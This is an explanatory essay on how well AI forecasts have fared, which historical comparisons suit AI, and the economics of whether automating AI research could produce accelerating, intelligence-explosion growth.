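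The best evidence for learning comes from people who answered the same question twice. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 meant a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and an 8 meant a technology of the century, such as electricity. Superforecasters' average rose most, from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the general public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. If the change had spread through the media, it should have affected the public at least as much. Superforecasters had good reason to revise, because they had recently forecast AI progress badly. Most panellists changed their estimates little, and some lowered them.

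*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the *AI 2027* team's forecasts earlier, after the team had pushed them back in 2025. The forecasts were for AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

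Most of their reasons for the revision were measurements. METR had improved its method and tested new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time in which AI's time horizon doubles from 5.5 months to 4. But he also reduced the horizon he thought the milestone required, from three years of work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, which on a simple exponential trend would take a little over six months, or about a third of his revision. The team also gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automation even sooner. It was openly letting the industry's expectations influence its forecast, although people inside the companies may also know something that outsiders don't.

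Two more revisions followed in the same direction. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, since nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its date for AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. Someone who has taken all the available evidence into account shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision. A run of revisions in one direction therefore means that forecasters are either getting carried away or learning too slowly, and their scores help to show which.

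### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects including AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what then happened in AI:

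| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The same improvement in language models lay behind the results on all four questions, so they count as a single surprise. Still, that surprise was in the opposite direction from the one the critics' argument implies.

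The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, another prominent field. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. Since the participants expected too much of one fashionable technology and too little of another, they weren't simply cautious about all new technology.

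Individual participants also failed to beat a simple formula that used the Boeing engineer's method of extending the current trend. The formula did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, and three years is much shorter than the fifty over which the aviation forecast went wrong. But most human judgement did not outperform extrapolation on these questions, and people who reject extrapolation on principle need a method that does.

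AI's progress in mathematics has since surprised forecasters again. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 thought AI was more than ten years from solving a Millennium Prize problem. Williams reports that in 2026 AI systems produced a computer-checked proof for one of these problems, before the mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts who in 2025 gave AI no more than a 30 per cent chance of solving such a problem by 2040 also underestimated it, since it did so about fourteen years before that date.

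Some groups' forecasts were about right or too optimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in 2023 and judged the researchers' timing about right overall, though it acknowledged that the checks were subjective. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

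Todd regards that as a small error, and over a period of six months it is. If the same ratio held over longer periods, something a company leader promised within five years could take fifteen.

### How the scenarios have done

*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published an earlier year-by-year scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He therefore wasn't following the boom that ChatGPT began, although researchers were already excited about large language models. Williams judges that the scenario has held up surprisingly well. But many people have written about the future of AI, and this scenario attracts attention partly because it turned out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

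Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. The AI 2027 scenario has AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65 per cent of the pace, or between about August 2027 and the end of 2028 at 75 per cent.

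Individual results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85 per cent, up from 72, but the best model reached 74.5, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was well behind the prediction. At the end of 2025, the graders estimated that it was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

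That shortfall matters more than the missed test score because the rest of the scenario depends on faster research. The grade in February would have been 75 per cent if the graders, who were grading their own predictions, had averaged individual predictions instead of categories of predictions, though they considered that method worse. Their figure for time horizons comes from METR's tests, so it doesn't reflect the much larger gap that Naam found when he compared the scenario with AI's performance in companies' daily work.

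### The sceptics' record

Unlike most sceptics, Rodney Brooks published dated predictions, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He made them on 1 January 2018. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concluded that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic.

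Brooks has a good case on physical technology. He said that electric cars would not make up 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5 per cent. He also expected that no robot would be able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, says that nobody has yet reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of those tasks. But he failed to predict the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years.

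Many of his predictions take the form "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so it counts as correct whether the technology comes a year after the date or never. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a similar advantage in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*. He counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and expects no human-level general AI in 2026 or 2027. Someone who predicts every year that a great breakthrough won't come in the next year or two will nearly always be right, even if the breakthrough eventually comes.

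Brooks also has to judge whether his predictions have come true. He predicted that driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would not operate in any major US city before 2032. Waymo now runs a service that feels to passengers much like Uber without a driver. Brooks replies that its cars aren't truly driverless, because remote staff advise them and other workers go out to deal with problems such as doors left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his argument. Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

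But in a later review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he agreed to count services with remote operators when judging whether fifty cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. By that standard, his prediction for 2032 appears to have failed already.

Brooks's claim to have foreseen the rise of language models is weaker. In 2018, he predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" beyond deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But language models are deep learning on a larger scale. He had also written that AI had achieved less than 1 per cent of human-level intelligence and physical ability, a figure he admitted making up, and that it would consist of separate solutions to separate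 problems for a long time. On language and software, that now looks too pessimistic.

### Capabilities and effects

AI forecasters have done well mostly on what software can do, and Brooks on how quickly machines enter homes and streets. Brooks distinguishes the speeds of new ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change, and thinks people go wrong by assuming they are all the same.

A survey that asked about both capabilities and effects shows the same division, with one large exception. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030:

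| Measure for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
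| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were close on most of the tests, but expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure, which was several months out of date. Revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, although many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

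Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not that AI has changed how they live or how much the economy produces. Accuracy in predicting AI test scores is also weak evidence of who is right about the long run. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether those scores will turn into useful work.

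The record on economic effects is too short to settle that disagreement. We can't answer the tournament's questions about how many people in rich countries will still be in the labour force, and how much of US output will come from software and information services, until 2030.

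## Which past events should AI be compared with?

AI's own record is short, so forecasters compare it with older events, but they disagree about which ones resemble it. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a way of automating jobs, the object of an investment boom, an old research goal and perhaps a new kind of mind. Each description puts AI in a different class of past events with a different base rate. Forecasters can't determine which class to use from history alone, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

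Answers to this question vary widely, as an argument on the forum LessWrong shows. A contributor called taw classed the belief in superintelligence with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson compared machine intelligence with farming and industry, and expected an economy that doubles within weeks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, compared it with the origin of life. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, and pointed out that whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled one of these cases and not the others.

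| Comparison | Past cases | Implied speed | Implied size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Electricity, the internet | Decades | Large, but within the range of past technologies |
| Alarms about automation | 1960s, 1980s | Machines replace jobs at the usual rate | Modest in any one decade |
| AI booms | 1960s, 1980s | A bust within years | Small until the next boom |
| Growth transitions | Farming, industry | Rare, then over within a few years | An economy that doubles in weeks or months |
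| New kinds of mind | Humans among primates | Sudden once it starts | As large as any change in history |
| Ambitious research goals | Successes in physics, medicine, transport | A few per cent chance per decade | No implication |

### Electricity and the internet

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first comparison in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because people and organisations must first change how they work. In a World Bank talk of the same name, Narayanan gave the electrification of factories as an example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory.

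Early figures on AI use fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The economist Bryan Caplan also expects AI to take decades, as electricity and the internet did. His *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager on the question that runs to the end of 2044.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) extended the comparison to side effects. Railways produced bubbles and monopolies, engines displaced farm workers, and coal mines were dangerous before effective regulation, so similar problems with AI would not make it exceptional. He also noted that US growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But that is weak evidence for the comparison with electricity, because most forecasters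 who expect explosive growth don't expect it to have begun by 2026.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI is closer to smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years, than to the personal computer. This shows that the base rate for adoption can vary greatly depending on which examples are chosen, even within one class of technology. However, people could adopt smartphones without their employers reorganising anything, so the speed at which phones spread is weak evidence of how quickly AI will raise output. The essay concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

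The essay's larger objection is that earlier technologies helped people think, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, makes a related argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and thinks the resulting models will make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. If the group is right, the history of electricity could still be a good guide to how fast factories and hospitals change, but not to how fast AI improves.

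Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is much less knowable than electricity or the internet. That is more a reason to widen the error bars in both directions than to expect faster change.

A further reply, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a large share of human work, which would be highly abnormal. Narayanan's precedent for this is the Industrial Revolution, which he says also redefined nearly all work. He therefore uses electricity as the precedent for how fast change will happen and the Industrial Revolution for how large it will eventually be. Hanson also uses the Industrial Revolution, but as a precedent for a sudden jump in the growth rate. So two people can choose the same past event and still disagree about which of its features will recur.

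### Earlier alarms and earlier booms

Hanson has also argued that people have overreacted to automation before. *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson 2015) reviews a book by Martin Ford that predicted that robots would cause mass unemployment. Prominent academics gave similar warnings in the 1960s, and a second wave of warnings in the 1980s persuaded Hanson to leave graduate school in physics for AI research. Each time, displaced workers found other jobs.

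Besides listing false alarms, Hanson pointed out that computers had been getting dramatically cheaper for seventy years, while machines had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate. He inferred that jobs differ widely in the computing power needed to automate them, so each fall in price makes only a few more jobs worth automating. He saw no reason to expect a large cluster of jobs to become automatable at once.

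Events since then have mostly favoured Hanson on employment. Ford relied on a 2013 estimate that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Hanson objected that the estimate came mainly from the researchers' subjective labelling of about 70 occupations. Thirteen years after the estimate, nothing close to that share of jobs has disappeared. Hanson also bet that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40 per cent by 2025, and it stayed well above that level. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, he offered 20–1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, 1.56 per cent of the US economy in 2012, would not exceed 5 per cent by the same year, and it stayed well below that.

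The comparison with past automation is weakest where a single system can do many kinds of work. Earlier machines were mostly specialised, so engineers had to build a new one for each job. A general model could affect many occupations at once and so create the cluster that Hanson saw no reason to expect, although employment figures don't show one so far.

Past AI booms overlap with these alarms, but they concern research and investment more than jobs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson counted bursts of excitement in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s. He said people's main evidence in each was impressive demonstrations of things machines couldn't do before. In the 1960s, for instance, people thought a machine able to play chess could do anything. He saw no sign from the outside that the boom under way in 2019 was different.

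If we count only the AI booms that ended in the funding collapses of the 1970s and late 1980s, both failed, but with so few cases the true failure rate could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent. Comparing AI with its past booms has also led to at least one bad forecast. In TechSpot's *This AI boom will also bust*, written some years before ChatGPT, Hanson compared deep learning to a technology that improves only very large pipes. He concluded that, so far as the boom rested on grander hopes, it "must soon bust". It instead grew into the largest AI boom yet.

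Hanson's estimates of when human-level AI would arrive have held up worse. He asked experienced researchers how far their own parts of the field had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level, and saw no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI has since advanced much faster than that in mathematics and programming, though progress in household robotics has been far slower.

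A bust could still come, because investors may have paid too much for data centres. It would not necessarily stop the technology, since people kept using the internet after the dot-com crash of 2000. Anyone who predicts a bust should therefore say whether they mean that share prices will fall, research will slow or people will use AI less.

### Farming, industry and the first humans

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* treats history as a series of abrupt transitions between growth rates. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years, the number of farmers doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. According to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, growth therefore accelerated about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry.

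An acceleration of the same size today would reduce the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own estimates were shorter, at a week to a month. He thought the transition would take a few years at most and would be substantially overdue within a century. He considered human-level machine intelligence a good candidate for the cause.

This comparison implies faster growth than almost any AI company forecasts, yet it comes from Hanson, who also uses the history of automation to argue for calm. The two positions are compatible if the change is enormous but distant. However, the growth series has only a few members, and they are measured in different units: brain size, then population, then economic output. Hanson gave a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. Statistical models of growth use much more data, but they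 also depend on these few transitions.

Yudkowsky grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outdo evolution. The second event is the basis of a popular comparison between humans and other primates. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and is built on much the same plan, yet humans have been to the Moon and control whether chimpanzees keep any forest. A modest change in a mind may therefore bring an enormous change in power, and someone extending the trend in apes' use of tools would not have predicted what humans can do.

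However, the arrival of humans was sudden only by the standards of evolution. At one doubling every 230,000 years, the population doubled about nine times in the first two million years. Hanson told AI Impacts that language and cultural evolution seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clear difference in its architecture. If so, much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people accumulated over many generations. AI models already learn from that knowledge, so they may not get a second jump from it, although they can share new discoveries much faster than people can.

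Evolution also didn't select for engineering ability, so there was no reason for technical ability to improve steadily before humans appeared. AI companies do train their models for useful abilities, and they test them constantly. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reported on an MIT study of thousands of real tasks across the US economy, which found that AI's abilities were rising steadily instead of in sudden leaps. This is evidence against a jump like the one from apes to humans, at least while people still do most of the research, but not against fast progress, which can also be steady.

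### Ambitious research goals

One can also ignore AI's effects and ask how long researchers usually take to reach a very difficult goal. Davidson (2021) did this for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining the goal as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

He imagined a forecaster who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Every year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that human-level AI does not yet exist, but nothing else. Davidson treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *t* failures, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the next year is

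1 ÷ (*m* + *t*)

where 1/*m* is the chance they gave to success in the very first year. A larger *m* means that they expected the problem to be harder. They would have given even odds of success within the first *m* − 1 years.

By the end of 2026, there have been 70 failures. Suppose that *m* is 2, the value implied by Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for someone who knows nothing about the chance of success. The chance of failure is then 71/72 in 2027, 72/73 in 2028, and so on up to 80/81 in 2036. When we multiply these ten fractions, most of the terms cancel and leave 71/81, so the chance of success within ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12 per cent. With Davidson's central value of *m* = 300, the same calculation gives 1 − 369/379, or about 3 per cent.

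The next table applies the formula to the rates that Davidson drew from several reference classes.

| Source of the starting assumption | *m* | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Chance of success in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 2 | 1.4% | 12% |
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic estimate | 50 | 41% | 7.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society (upper limit) | 130 | 65% | 4.8% |
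| Notable mathematical conjectures | 170 | 71% | 4.0% |
| Davidson's central estimate | 300 | 81% | 2.6% |
| Ambitious research goals, lower limit | 3,000 | 98% | 0.3% |

The estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. With *m* = 2, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance of success from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. With *m* = 300, they reduce it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who always expected the problem to take centuries learns little from seventy years without success, so the failure to build human-level AI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away.

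The starting assumptions are uncertain. To compare AI with other ambitious research goals, Davidson listed 11 major scientific and technical successes, which took a median of 75 years. Counting from 1956, AI would reach that median in 2031. Because the list contains only successes, Davidson lowered his estimate. He also considered applying the same method to every transformative technology that researchers were pursuing in 2020. A high success rate would imply an implausible number of transformations per decade, so he put the first-year chance of success below 1 in 100. This check helps guard against being unusually optimistic about a technology because it is the leading one of its time.

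Mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson thought them the least relevant class. The rate at which they were solved now has another problem, because it reflects the pace of human mathematicians and AI has begun to solve famous conjectures.

Counting calendar years also leaves out how much effort goes into each one. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted calendar years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers' working years and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing quickly. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, and he found anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible.

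Hanson objected that such methods treat research as a lottery. If human-level AI might come from one great discovery, an average wait of 200 years means a chance of about half a per cent every year, including the next. But he argued that innovation usually consists of many small steps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. If AI progresses in the same way and still has far to go, the chance of success next year is close to zero. It rises sharply only as researchers approach the goal, so how much progress remains matters more than how long they have been working.

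Davidson's method deliberately ignores how far current AI is from human level. The isolated forecaster would give the same 3 per cent whether the best AI of 2026 could barely add or had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because AI was then far below human level, but by December 2026 it probably makes them too low.

### When should comparison give way to mechanism?

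Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which past events to compare AI with on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. *The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky, 2008) divides forecasting problems into three kinds. When we understand every part precisely, as with the path of a Moon rocket, we can calculate a result nobody has seen before. When a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, we should expect the usual result and ignore our reasons for thinking this time is different. When the underlying causes have changed, past cases no longer help much, and we can only reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions about the direction of change.

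He put self-improving AI in the last group. His example was Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, which depended on engineers whose brains had always run at the same speed. He thought that if minds a million times faster replaced those engineers, progress should speed up whatever the historical trend, though he didn't claim to know by how much.

Hanson answered that every forecast uses abstractions, which ignore some details and keep others. We need a hammer's size to know whether it will fit in a tool kit, and we need to know that it conducts electricity to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm. The creation of machine minds will differ in detail from all past events, but past events can still be informative. Hanson preferred the abstractions economists use to study growth, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He said Yudkowsky relied on abstractions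 he had worked out himself.

Yudkowsky replied that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly determines the conclusion. One might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by knowing that it killed other people or by knowing what it does to nerves and muscles, but only the second method works for a kind of creature that nobody has poisoned before.

In his later essay, Yudkowsky also questioned whether the evidence for simply comparing a new case with past ones applied to AI. In one experiment, students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they had with earlier work. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied only on what happened last time. But he argued that this works when the past cases closely resemble each other and the new one, whereas farming and the Industrial Revolution are much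 less alike and there are very few such events. Hanson responded that it was unfair to accuse him of ending the discussion with one projection, because he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's practical disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later compared their incidental predictions, judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. It did not test the central disagreement, since nobody had built a superintelligence.

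Yudkowsky is right that choosing a reference class requires some theory of causes. Hanson needs one to explain why farming belongs in the same class as AI and printing does not. But Yudkowsky's method has no track record. He admitted in 2008 that he couldn't think of a historical case in which loose causal reasoning had competed with extrapolation across such a change. He also predicts a direction without a date or a rate, so his reasoning alone can't support a forecast such as superintelligence by 2030.

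### Combining the comparisons

Davidson recommends listing several classes, deriving a rate from each and weighting them by relevance. The weights should also change as evidence comes in. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had given equal weight to *m* = 2 and *m* = 300. Seventy failures in a row were 58 times as likely under *m* = 300, so *m* = 2 should now have less than 2 per cent of the weight. The combined chance for the next ten years is then 2.8 per cent, less than half the simple average of the two separate estimates, 12 and 3 per cent.

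This works only for classes that bear on the same question. Research goals help estimate when human-level AI will arrive, electricity helps estimate how quickly people will put it to use, and farming and industry help estimate how fast an economy might eventually grow. A forecaster can therefore expect human-level AI soon and slow economic change afterwards without contradiction.

Direct evidence should count for more when a class of past events has few members, when those members differ greatly, and when the process that produced them has changed. Raising Davidson's 2.6 per cent to even odds would require evidence about 37 times as likely if human-level AI were coming within ten years as if it weren't. Impressive demonstrations alone don't meet that standard, because they also preceded the earlier disappointments.

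The AI models of 2026 are stronger evidence than a chess program was in the 1960s, because the models that prove theorems also write software and do many other kinds of work. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive should now give more weight to measurements of what these models can do, and how fast they are improving, than to a prior based only on years of failure. There is still little direct evidence about how quickly AI will change the economy, so the history of electricity and computers deserves considerable weight. There is no direct evidence about growth after superintelligence, so forecasters have to rely on a few loose comparisons and on reasoning about causes.

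## Why might automating invention break the pattern?

A sufficiently capable AI might design its own successor, which an aircraft can't do. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed everyone at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine would design better machines than people can. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make" (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

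Good gave a reason to think the machine could build a better one, but he didn't say how much better it would be or how quickly it could be built. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. The argument for an explosion therefore also needs a premise about how much each improvement contributes to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this contribution the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identified it as the key issue. Economists who study innovation already had an equation for something similar.

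### Why steady progress takes more and more research

The equation is known as the idea production function. In its simplest form it is

growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as how much useful work AI software gets out of a given chip. R is research effort, and c is a constant that converts effort into progress. The last term describes how progress gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0, it doesn't get harder. If β is 1, a technology that is twice as good needs twice as much effort for the next 1 per cent of improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a fuller version in which doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, partly because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

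With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth slows. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years, the third four and the fourth eight. To keep the growth rate steady, research effort has to grow β times as fast as the technology.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found roughly this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports their estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015, doubling about every sixteen years. The US economy did not grow faster as a result. They found the same pattern in computer chips, farming and medicine. Human research effort can't outgrow the population for ever, so if people do all the research, progress must eventually slow.

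### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI can do all the research on AI software, meaning algorithms, training data and methods, while the amount of hardware stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in step with A, and we can replace one with the other:

growth rate of A = c × A × A^(−β) = c × A^(1−β)

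The constant c now also covers the number of chips. Growth speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1.

Researchers usually express this condition in terms of r, the returns to research, which is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The equation implies that, once a lot of research has been done, A^β is proportional to cumulative effort. Doubling that effort doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times. This means r = 1/β, and growth accelerates when r is above 1.

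If r is 1.2, β is about 0.83. Each doubling of A then doubles the research effort but makes further progress 2^0.83, or 1.78, times as hard, so the growth rate rises by about 12 per cent (2 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 1.12). If r is 0.8, β is 1.25 and each doubling makes progress 2.38 times as hard, so the growth rate falls by about 16 per cent.

These changes add up slowly at first. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

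| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 3.2 months | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Growth with an r of 1.05, just above the threshold of 1, would look much like growth with an r of 0.95 for years. But whenever r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

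The equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each feedback cycle takes rapidly approaches zero, though growth can still be faster than exponential. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so the 19-day doubling in the last row would be over long before a lab finished training a new model from scratch. Labs might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss both options in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* but found no direct evidence of how much slow processes like training would slow progress.

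### Is r above 1 for AI software?

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the technology's growth rate by the growth rate of research effort, because effort grows β times as fast as the technology when the technology grows steadily. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the staff of leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

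Earlier estimates fall on both sides of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how fast several kinds of software had improved with how fast research inputs had grown, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, used a central value of 1.2. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) found a lower value for chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found a higher one for language models. The last column shows what each central value would imply for the growth rate under the simple equation.

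| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Growth rate after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 | unchanged or higher |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 12% higher |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% lower |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 15% higher |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 39% higher |
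| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% higher |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. Ho and Whitfill warned that the data on both research inputs and results were very imperfect.

The largest uncertainty is how fast the software is improving. Tadepalli combined four measurements, and dividing each by the same growth in staff shows how much depends on the choice:

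| What got more efficient | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Running language models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

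The first row matters most in theory, because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a lab can have. But it is based on the prices of a few open models over a short period. The image-classifier figure is from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. Their 95 per cent interval ran from 4 to 25 months, so the estimate is rough even though the field is well studied.

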